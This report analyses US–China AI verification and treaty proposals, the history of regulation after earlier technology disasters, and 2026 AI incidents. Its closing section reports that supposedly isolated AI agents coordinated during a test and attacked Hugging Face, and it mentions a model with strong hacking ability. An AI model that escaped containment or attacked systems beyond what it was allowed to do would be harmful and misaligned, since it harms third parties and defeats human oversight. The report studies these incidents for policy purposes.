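| Forbidden | New training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research into better training methods and AI chips | All new training at first; later, secret frontier research and very rapid self-improvement | Using AI chips for large-scale training |
| Inspectors | American and Chinese officials, with a joint technical body | Auditors from both countries | An international agency |
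| Response to a violation | Sanctions, then sabotage or force as a last resort | The other side destroys data centres built since the deal | The country loses the right to run its chips; other governments decide on penalties |

#### The draft treaty

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would form an executive council, which other countries could later join. Within 120 days every member would have to move all but its smallest groups of AI chips into declared sites. Companies could use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model only if they used approved methods and had written permission from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could retrain one with more than 10²³ FLOP.

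A member that suspected cheating could demand an explanation within five days. It could also ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, which the host country would have to open within 24 hours. If a violation continued, the council could call for sanctions or make the country give up hardware. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could hack, seize or bomb the facilities involved, including those of a country that had never joined. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to remove or disable its AI chips.

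A serious weakness of the draft is that its council must approve every challenge inspection unanimously. The council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. This part of the draft is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a better rule. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council votes to stop it, though no state has ever requested one.

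Military force is also a much more credible threat against a small country than against the treaty's two founders, the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, that the United States would give up its lead under it, and that secrets could leak to inspectors.

#### Plan A

Plan A would begin with a temporary worldwide pause in training and a declaration by each country of its computing power, according to *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1. After long negotiations, companies would resume training under "Total Research Transparency", which would require them to publish their methods. Each government would regulate its own companies while the other checked. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that chip factories would sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors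 from both countries would make sure they did.

Plan A deals with the overhang of chips that would build up during the slowdown by giving each side a way to destroy the computing power the other has added since the deal. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country could hold a kill switch for its rival's new data centres, or both could build their new data centres abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war.

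Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion. But the team gives something like Plan A only a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks it would still carry a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how the two governments would watch and threaten each other, but gives them no procedures for making decisions together. If American officials thought a new model was safe to train and Chinese officials did not, there would be no rule for settling the dispute, and either side might conclude that the deal had failed. Another critique, *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, notes that in the disasters the scenario imagines, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to companies and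 leaders talk themselves into taking risks.

Plan A's supporters and critics also disagree about publishing research. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to restrict publication, because someone might otherwise discover and share a method that made superintelligence possible on modest hardware. Another replied that if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of such a method and could use it secretly. In that case, restricting publication would leave the method with the two governments best able to hide a large project.

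#### Safeguards on the nuclear model

Under the safeguards approach, a country may keep using AI chips as long as inspectors can confirm that it is not training dangerous models, which gives it a reason to let them in. The IAEA already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. It reports countries that break the rules to other governments and the UN Security Council, rather than punishing them itself.

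An agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would suit the countries that joined later better than it would suit the United States and China as founders. The treaty requires full safeguards only of countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and China choose which of their civilian facilities to offer for inspection, and as permanent members of the Security Council, each can veto a penalty against itself. North Korea left the treaty, tested a bomb in 2006, and has kept its weapons despite sanctions.

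### What each side could check

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of an agreement into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country's declared AI work is what the country says it is, that this work follows the rules, that declared data centres are doing nothing else, and that the country has no large hidden ones. A government that wanted to cheat would need to evade only one of these checks. If inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing a breach of each of the first three but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the government would hide a data centre. The chance of detection would then be about 30%, slightly less than the two states in the earlier table would need even at a 20% danger.

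The paper describes six largely separate ways to gather evidence: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Whistleblowers, interviews and spying need little preparation. A government could probably evade the three technical methods until engineers had made substantial progress on them.

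If whistleblowers, interviews and spies each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87.5%, which would be enough for every row of the earlier table. But they are not really independent, because a government that kept its researchers loyal or frightened might defeat all three at once. Scher and colleagues propose offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which might help more in countries that people can easily leave.

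| Claim | Could a rival state check it now? |
|---|---|
| A declared data centre still has all its chips | Yes, by counting them |
| Those chips are switched off | Yes, by visiting and measuring power use |
| No hidden site has 10,000 or more chips | Probably, with satellites and spies |
| No hidden site has about 1,000 chips | Unclear |
| Running chips are only serving customers | Not reliably |
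| Nobody is secretly developing better methods | Only through informants, interviews and spying |

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Finding out what the chips are being used for is harder, because the monitoring technology is immature. The AI Futures Project therefore warns that if the United States and China made a deal unprepared, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time. Spending money on verification now would make a later agreement cheaper and more likely.

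Verification would require some trust even with good equipment. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* rejects the idea that Plan A would be "trustless". Each country would still have to trust the first declarations of computing power, the monitoring devices and the people settling disputes, and believe that its rival was not using inspections to spy. Others object that chip tracking would create a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that this is a familiar overreaction to ordinary regulation. However, the draft treaty would also monitor the employment of AI researchers, which is less like ordinary regulation.

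### What START inspectors could see

The closest precedent is START, a series of treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited their long-range nuclear weapons. The 1991 treaty limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, each country could make up to 18 inspections a year. American inspectors would arrive at a Russian missile base at short notice and choose a missile. The Russians would open its front, keeping the warheads covered, and the inspectors would count the shapes under the covers. This let them learn how many warheads the missile carried without seeing how the warheads worked.

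Inspectors could count AI chips in a similar way without seeing a company's weights. But they would learn much less from the count, because a company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Cheating could also be much faster. Russia could not have built hundreds of extra missiles in a few weeks, but the New Carlisle data centre has enough chips to repeat GPT-6 Astra's training computation in less than six weeks. Occasional visits could easily miss that, so the draft treaty would keep inspectors at the sites, as the United States did for more than a decade at the gates of a Soviet, and then Russian, missile factory at Votkinsk.

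The United States and the Soviet Union took a long time to accept such inspections. Their 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they could not reliably detect them, and their 1972 agreement on missiles relied on satellites to check compliance. They did not agree to regular inspections on each other's soil until 1987. They tended to limit what they could already detect, which for AI would mean starting with very large data centres and leaving secret research for later. If the United States and China also took 24 years to reach regular inspections, AI might become dangerous long before then.

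New START also shows that good inspections are not enough to keep a treaty in force. The United States and Russia suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. As Friedman argues, monitoring can reveal a violation, but it cannot give a country a reason to stay in an agreement when its leaders or the balance of power change.

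China has much less experience with this kind of agreement. It was never part of START, refused an American invitation to join nuclear talks with Russia in 2020, and broke off arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. A similar dispute could interrupt AI inspections.

Kokotajlo prefers to compare an AI agreement to the alliance of the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials worked together constantly against Germany even though Soviet spies were stealing the secrets of the American atomic bomb. He thinks an AI agreement would need hundreds of officials on each side in daily contact, rather than one signing ceremony. But the wartime allies had a common enemy that was already attacking one of them, and few leaders yet see AI that way.

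### Threats in place of trust

Some strategists would rely on deterrence instead. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, proposed in 2025, a government that saw its rival nearing superintelligence would threaten to sabotage the project. It might begin with hacking and, if that failed, attack the data centres. Each side would hold back because it expected the other to strike if it went ahead. To make mistakes less likely, supporters want governments to explain in advance how they would respond, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

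If the threat works, neither country has to trust the other's promises, because neither can safely win by racing. The precedents for such attacks are not very encouraging. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer worm, Stuxnet, to destroy about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges by 2010. Iran replaced them and expanded its programme, and in June 2025 the United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites.

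Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States and China do, so an American strike on a data centre in Inner Mongolia, or a Chinese strike on one in Indiana, could start a nuclear war. Hacking would be less dangerous but also less effective, because a company can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy.

A government would also need to know when to act. It can watch a data centre being built, but it may not notice when the AI inside begins to speed up research. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could give only an uncertain estimate of how much the company's progress had accelerated. A foreign intelligence agency would probably know less, so it might attack too late or attack a harmless project.

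Data centres that are easy to destroy could also tempt a rival to strike first. Plan A is meant to reduce that temptation by making a country that destroys its rival's new computing power expect to lose its own. Both countries would have agreed to this threat beforehand, so carrying it out might be less likely to lead to war. They would first have to trust each other enough to install the kill switches.

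### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Nothing the two governments have agreed to so far would slow AI development. Their main earlier commitment was a November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests building on it with official talks about other military uses of AI. It also warns that the governments disagree about the United Nations' role in governing AI and the values that rules should reflect.

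Unofficial contacts are more developed than official ones. Tsinghua University's CISS, a centre for security research, has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Washington-based Brookings Institution since October 2019. Participants in such talks can prepare definitions and proposals, but they cannot commit their governments to anything.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. At the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted them, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". The two sides agreed to continue their dialogue on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reports that they agreed on a safety channel, but Mills describes only a plan to discuss how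 each country would notify the other of AI incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump gave no details. He still rejected global regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

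Bessent reported the most specific result the next day. He told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

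Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. China's account said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Without an agreed text, they could later disagree about what counts as a major military action, or about whether they had promised anything.

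China's public position is friendlier to cooperation than Washington's, but this is weak evidence that China would stop developing frontier AI. A country can keep AI under human control, by its own definition, while developing it as fast as possible. China also has an interest in rules that would slow the United States, which leads. A halt that froze both countries at their current levels would be less attractive to China because it would preserve the American lead. Beijing's response to a request for American inspections of Chinese data centres would be a better test of its intentions, but Washington has not publicly made one.

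The two countries might bargain over chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used advanced chips, it could replace some of its broad export bans with narrower rules. China would get more computing power in return for letting Americans monitor how it used the chips. But American opponents would object that China might keep the chips and later expel the monitors. The United States instead tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting.

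In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes a more modest approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country could continue its safety work even when relations were bad, but this would not assure either government that the other had slowed down.

Scher and colleagues outline one hypothetical path to a strict treaty. The two governments would first make joint declarations, then set up secure channels between officials and warn each other before very large training runs, and only later accept limits. The summits of 2026 produced some general declarations and discussion of a channel. Neither government has publicly offered to warn the other before a training run.

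## What disasters did to the regulation of earlier technologies

People who doubt that governments would slow AI today often think a disaster would change that. Some past disasters led governments to close whole industries or impose controls that lasted decades. Others led only to a short pause, or to almost nothing.

### Two theories of how crises change policy

The American political scientist John Kingdon set out the better-known theory in a 1984 book, after interviewing people who worked on US health and transport policy. He described three streams of activity that run largely independently. In the first, people try to get officials to notice problems. In the second, specialists work out proposals. The third is politics, which includes elections, interest groups and what politicians think the public wants. A major change becomes possible when someone presents a ready proposal as the solution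 to a pressing problem while the politics are favourable, an opportunity Kingdon called a policy window.

A proposal usually has to exist before a problem gets attention, because attention often moves elsewhere before anyone can design a solution from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). Most opportunities to change policy pass unused. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) attributes this partly to conservatives having wanted many of the act's provisions for years. The commission that investigated the attacks was created more than a year after they happened.

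Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, studied the crises themselves. Kingdon had used "focusing event" for a disaster, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland limited the term to events that are sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of possible harm. They must also affect a particular place or community, and the public and officials must learn about them at almost the same time. His book *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

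Kingdon's theory predicts that even a terrible disaster will change little if nobody has a proposal ready or the politics are wrong. Birkland expects a disaster to bring a surge of attention that advocates can use to break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but he does not expect it to create a new policy by itself. Congress had argued about oil spill laws for years before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

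Slow disasters fit Birkland's theory less well. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) found that COVID-19 took up much of Congress's attention, but that governments had not yet learned much from it that they could apply to similar hazards. The paper also cites research suggesting that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for policy change, and that experience of a problem usually has to build up first.

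The table compares eight cases.

| Case | What happened | How soon the government acted | What it stopped | How long that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | Half a reactor core melted, but little radiation escaped | Within months | New reactor licences | About 17 months, until the next full-power licence |
| Fukushima, Japan, 2011 | Three reactors melted down | Two months | All 54 reactors, by May 2012 | 15 have restarted |
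| Fukushima, seen from Germany | No harm in Germany | Three days | Eight of 17 reactors, then the rest by 2023 | Permanent |
| Fukushima, seen from France | No harm in France | A safety review within weeks | No reactors | Does not apply |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | No known harm | Scientists paused first; federal guidelines took two years | Some experiments | Seven months to two years |
| Virus research, United States, 2014 | Laboratory accidents with no known infections | About four months | New federal funding for some experiments | 38 months |
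| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | More than 10,000 babies born with malformations, few of them American | Under three months after the US press reported it | Sales of new drugs without federal approval | Still in force |
| US school shootings since 1999 | Repeated killings of children and teachers | Usually no major federal law | No type of gun nationwide | Does not apply |

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

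On 28 March 1979 a stuck valve let cooling water escape from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the problem and turned down the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident. But about 144,000 people left the area over five days. One survey found for the first time that more people opposed building new reactors than favoured it, according to a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

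After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences while it investigated. It allowed low-power testing again in February 1980, issued a full-power licence that August, and licensed more than 40 other reactors over the next nine years. Its new safety rules, which lasted longer than the pause in licensing, required better training for operators, at least two resident inspectors at each site, and plans to evacuate people within ten miles.

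Orders for nuclear reactors in the United States collapsed several years before the Three Mile Island accident, according to figures in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. Many people still believe the accident ended reactor construction in the country.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Reactors able to operate at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
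| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 71 |
| 1990 | 0 | 1 | 112 |

In the four years before the Three Mile Island accident, power companies ordered 13 reactors and cancelled 37. Growth in US energy consumption had dropped from 7% a year to between 1% and 2%, according to Vine, in *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development*. In the second half of 1974, power companies put off about half of their nuclear projects because their finances were worsening and forecasts of demand had fallen, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Some states had begun to restrict new plants, starting with Rhode Island in 1974 and California in 1976, mainly because the country had nowhere to store nuclear waste permanently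 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026).

The politics had changed too. For two decades the Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, with the support of a single congressional committee. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call this kind of arrangement a policy monopoly, meaning that a small group controls both how others see an issue and who gets to decide it (Brookings, *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, 2026). They concluded that the civilian nuclear option was "for all practical purposes, dead" by the time Congress broke up the commission in 1974.

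The accident probably made the decline worse. Power companies cancelled another 71 reactors from 1979 onwards, though they might have cancelled many of those anyway. The evacuation rule also gave opponents a new way to block plants. New York's government refused to help plan an evacuation around the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the owner eventually agreed never to run it. Massachusetts did the same with the Seabrook plant in neighbouring New Hampshire, largely because of the much worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986. The commission changed its rules to get around the refusal. In 1990 it licensed Seabrook, 17 years after the owners applied to build it.

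Public opposition alone did not stop plants that were nearly finished. In a poll the month after Chernobyl, 78% of respondents opposed building more reactors in the United States, yet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued 13 full-power licences in 1986 and 1987. US nuclear plants produced more than twice as much electricity in 1990 as in 1978.

### Three responses to Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

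Japan's reactors shut down gradually, without a single government order to close all 54. In May 2011, Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked the Chubu Electric Power Company to stop its Hamaoka plant because the area was at high risk of earthquakes. He had no legal power to insist, but the company agreed within days. Other reactors stopped for routine maintenance, and their owners could not get political approval to restart them. By May 2012 none was running. Two later restarted and ran for about a year, after which the country had no nuclear power until August 2015.

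A new regulator issued stricter standards in 2013, and every reactor had to pass a review before it could restart. By July 2026, 15 had restarted and 18 others still needed permission, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Japan* (2026). In January 2026, the company that owns Fukushima Daiichi restarted a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, its first restart since the disaster.

Japan replaced the lost power by saving electricity and burning more imported fuel, and the expense is now one reason politicians want the reactors back. The American Nuclear Society's *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident* (2026) quotes an opposition leader who wants to use nuclear power to limit energy bills. *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026) reports that in July the government announced a plan to replace two to five reactors by the 2040s.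 But Chubu had falsified data about the Hamaoka plant's resistance to earthquakes, and in September, fifteen years after the disaster, it withdrew its application to restart two reactors there.

Germany acted faster, although the accident happened about 9,000 kilometres away. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors a few months earlier, but she suspended the extension three days after the tsunami. The seven oldest reactors shut down, and an eighth that was already offline never restarted. In June parliament voted by a large majority to close the other nine by the end of 2022. An energy crisis delayed the last three closures until April 2023.

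Merkel's policy was mostly a return to a 2002 law to phase out nuclear power, passed by a government of Social Democrats and Greens. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement, and her party faced an election in the state of Baden-Württemberg on 27 March 2011. It lost, and the state got Germany's first Green premier. The power companies sued over the phase-out. Their lawsuits did not reopen the plants, but in 2021 the government agreed to pay four of the companies about €2.4 billion in compensation.

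France kept all 58 of its reactors running. Its regulator reviewed every plant, decided that none had to close immediately, and ordered extra protection against floods, earthquakes and power failures. A 2015 law set a target of reducing nuclear power's share of electricity from about 75% to 50% by 2025, but parliament later postponed the target to 2035 and abandoned it in 2023. France closed two reactors at Fessenheim in 2020 and connected a new one at Flamanville in 2024, so it now has 57.

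The two countries had the same information about the accident but very different alternatives to nuclear power. Nuclear plants supplied about 22% of Germany's electricity in 2010, and Germany had plenty of coal and growing wind and solar power. France got three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear plants and could not have replaced it in a few years at a reasonable cost. The French state also owned most of the company that ran the reactors, and both main parties had long supported nuclear power. The accident gave German opponents of nuclear power the chance to restore a law they had already won once, while French opponents had no such law and much less support.

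### Pausing research before a disaster

Governments and scientists have twice paused biological research without a mass disaster. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried about an experiment that would have put genes from a monkey tumour virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including those that might spread antibiotic resistance or genes from cancer viruses.

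The pause was voluntary, and scientists appear to have kept to it. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most experiments resume, with stricter laboratory precautions for riskier ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biological research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Laboratories that broke the guidelines could lose their federal money, but private companies did not have to follow them. Congress considered several bills to regulate both groups but passed none. As experiments continued without harm, the NIH relaxed its guidelines.

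The second pause followed a series of mistakes. In 2011, two teams announced that they had altered a deadly bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped similar work for about a year. In the summer of 2014, a federal laboratory may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Nobody is known to have become infected.

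That October, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. It also asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The NIH soon exempted some of the affected projects. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and replaced it with a review of each risky proposal before funding. Researchers with private or foreign money could have continued throughout.

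The pauses on DNA and virus experiments were easy to start because they covered only a few kinds of experiment, and scientists could work on something else in the meantime. The government could also use its control of research grants to support the virus pause and the DNA guidelines without a new law. This would be harder with frontier AI because companies pay for most of the work themselves. The Asilomar scientists also had little money at stake, but by the time Congress debated DNA research in 1977, biotechnology companies had begun to form and universities were lobbying against strict rules.

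### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Thalidomide led to one of the longest-lasting controls on any technology. A West German company began selling it in 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In November 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to babies born with missing or very short limbs, and the company withdrew it. More than 10,000 children worldwide had been born with malformations.

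The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety. The company that wanted to sell it had still given samples to more than 1,000 American doctors, and the FDA counted 17 American babies with malformations linked to the drug. In July 1962, the Washington Post reported how close the country had come to a much larger disaster. Congress then unanimously passed a new drug law, which President Kennedy signed on 10 October, 87 days after the article.

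Congress could act so quickly because Senator Estes Kefauver had already spent more than two years investigating drug companies. His bill was originally meant to lower drug prices, and opponents had weakened it before the scandal broke. The final law dropped his main measures on prices but required companies to prove that their drugs worked. That requirement did not address the problem with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative but unsafe. Like the Patriot Act, the law combined a response to the crisis with measures its supporters already wanted.

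The law's change to the approval process helps explain why the law lasted. Before 1962 a company could sell a new drug if the FDA failed to object in time, but afterwards it had to wait for the FDA's approval. Officials no longer needed public anger to keep a drug off the market, because they could do so by not acting. Japan's restart rules work in a similar way, while the American licensing pause of 1979 lasted only until the regulator decided to end it.

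In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them noticeably more effective. Others replied that the number had begun to fall before the law passed, so here too it is hard to separate the effect of a crisis from an existing trend.

### Why school shootings changed so little

American school shootings have highly visible victims. Two students murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999. A gunman killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, and another killed 26 at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012, 20 of them young children. After Sandy Hook, polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers. A bill to extend the checks failed in the Senate in April 2013, with 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

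Birkland and Regina Lawrence found that in the debate after the Columbine school shooting, people blamed violent entertainment, careless parents and a lack of money for prevention as well as guns. Congress mainly chose harsher penalties and funding for school security, which were within its powers and offended few voters. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on divisive subjects, each side responds to an event by heavily promoting its own account of the problem, so more attention does not produce agreement.

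The shootings did have some effect. Florida raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 in 2018, within weeks of a school shooting in Parkland. In June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed its most significant gun law in nearly three decades. The law tightened checks on buyers under 21 and paid for state programmes to take guns from dangerous people, but it did not ban any type of gun or require checks on every sale.

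Australia, by contrast, tightened its gun laws after a mass shooting. In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later, the federal and state governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, and the federal government then funded a buyback of about 650,000 guns. An official committee had recommended stricter controls six years earlier. The prime minister, John Howard, had just won a large majority, and Australians have no constitutional right to own guns. American advocates also had proposals and public support, but they faced a well-organised gun lobby and a Senate where 41 members could block a bill.

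### Which conditions mattered

Five conditions recur in these cases: visible victims, a clear cause, an already drafted remedy, weak or divided opponents, and substitutes for whatever the government restricts. None guarantees action. People probably overrate visible victims most. Germany closed its reactors although no Germans had been harmed, and scientists paused DNA research when nobody had been hurt. The Senate did not pass a background check bill even after 20 young children were killed at Sandy Hook.

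When a disaster has a clear cause, opponents of regulation find it harder to draw attention away from that cause. Thalidomide caused such unusual malformations that doctors could connect them to one drug. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, supporters of nuclear power could argue that the plant's backup safety systems had worked, because so little radiation had escaped.

In nearly every case where a government passed a lasting law within months of a disaster, someone had already drafted a proposal. Congress already has three AI bills that it could use in this way. But advocates usually write such proposals before they know what the disaster will be, so the law that passes may do little about the disaster's cause.

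Whether a technology has substitutes seems to affect how long a restriction on it lasts, as well as whether the restriction begins. Doctors had other sedatives, so they did not need thalidomide. Japan had no cheap replacement for its reactors, and its government has spent more than a decade trying to restart them. Germany closed its reactors despite the cost, although it delayed the last three closures when gas became scarce.

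The cases differ most clearly in the strength of the opposition, but this is also the easiest condition to misjudge in hindsight. Drug companies look weak in 1962 because they lost, although they had weakened Kefauver's bill only weeks earlier. A crisis can itself divide or silence opponents. Predicting the result of a future disaster would require judging their strength beforehand, which is much harder. Birkland admits a similar problem with his own theory, because researchers can tell how much influence an event had only by watching what follows.

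### Why famous cases mislead

These cases are also a biased sample, because historians and campaigners remember disasters that led to new laws and mostly forget those that didn't. Suppose ten of 100 serious accidents lead to new laws, and historians write about eight of those ten but only nine of the other 90. A reader will find that laws followed eight of the 17 well-known accidents, or 47%, when the true rate is 10%.

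Few people outside the nuclear industry remember the fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. In March 1975 a technician there used a lit candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. It led to more attention to fire prevention. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also acknowledges that other plants had similar malfunctions before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and that nobody had collected and shared the information. Those malfunctions could have served as warnings, but they did not become focusing events.

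## What AI incidents have changed in politics, and what a larger crisis could do

There was a series of AI incidents and alarming warnings in 2026, but no AI disaster comparable to Fukushima or thalidomide. Governments' reactions give some idea of how they might react to something worse.

| Event | What governments did next | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, April | Trump's order on early access to models, 2 June | Documented, partly by unnamed officials |
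| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July | California sues OpenAI, 16 November | Documented: the suit is about the break-in |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown, September | White House Accord, 29 September | Inferred from the timing |
| PHP2Shell and the Binance theft, October | Official warnings and a criminal investigation | No known limit on AI development followed |
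| Flight, bank and Microsoft outages, November | Lawmakers ask for a review board | Officials disagree about whether AI was involved |

### How Mythos changed White House policy

In April Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at hacking. According to Tom's Hardware, it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes Mythos as "the first model to trigger panic". Within weeks of Anthropic's decision, the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models, despite its distrust of regulation.

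The executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary early access for the government, is the best-documented case of a warning that led to federal action. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* links the order to fears inside the administration that attackers could use Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against critical infrastructure. Much of that account comes from unnamed officials, but it fits the order, which selects models by their hacking ability.

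Officials disagreed about how to respond to the warning. Politico's sources described three camps, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. David Sacks wanted few restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter ones because foreign adversaries might turn models like Mythos into weapons. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to volunteer an early look at their models.

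Wiles and Bessent won the argument among Trump's advisers. Tom's Hardware reports that an early draft would have made vetting compulsory, and WIRED reports that Trump shelved a later version after Sacks and AI companies objected. He signed a milder one after executives at several large AI companies told officials that their models would only become more powerful. Mythos got the president's attention in less than two months, but that argument determined what he signed.

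### The July break-in and the September warnings

According to an investigation by METR, about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents communicated with one another during a cybersecurity test in July, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed four months later, was the most direct government response. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

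The lawsuit concerns what one company has already done, and a court may take years to decide it. But three weeks after the suit, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supported SB 27, the bill to cap research compute. His support suggests, but doesn't prove, that the break-in made the state's officials more willing to limit development.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in early September and warned that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027, White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September and named the July break-in as one of his reasons. Coxon's resignation drew a great deal of public attention, but we can only guess whether it influenced Amodei or the White House.

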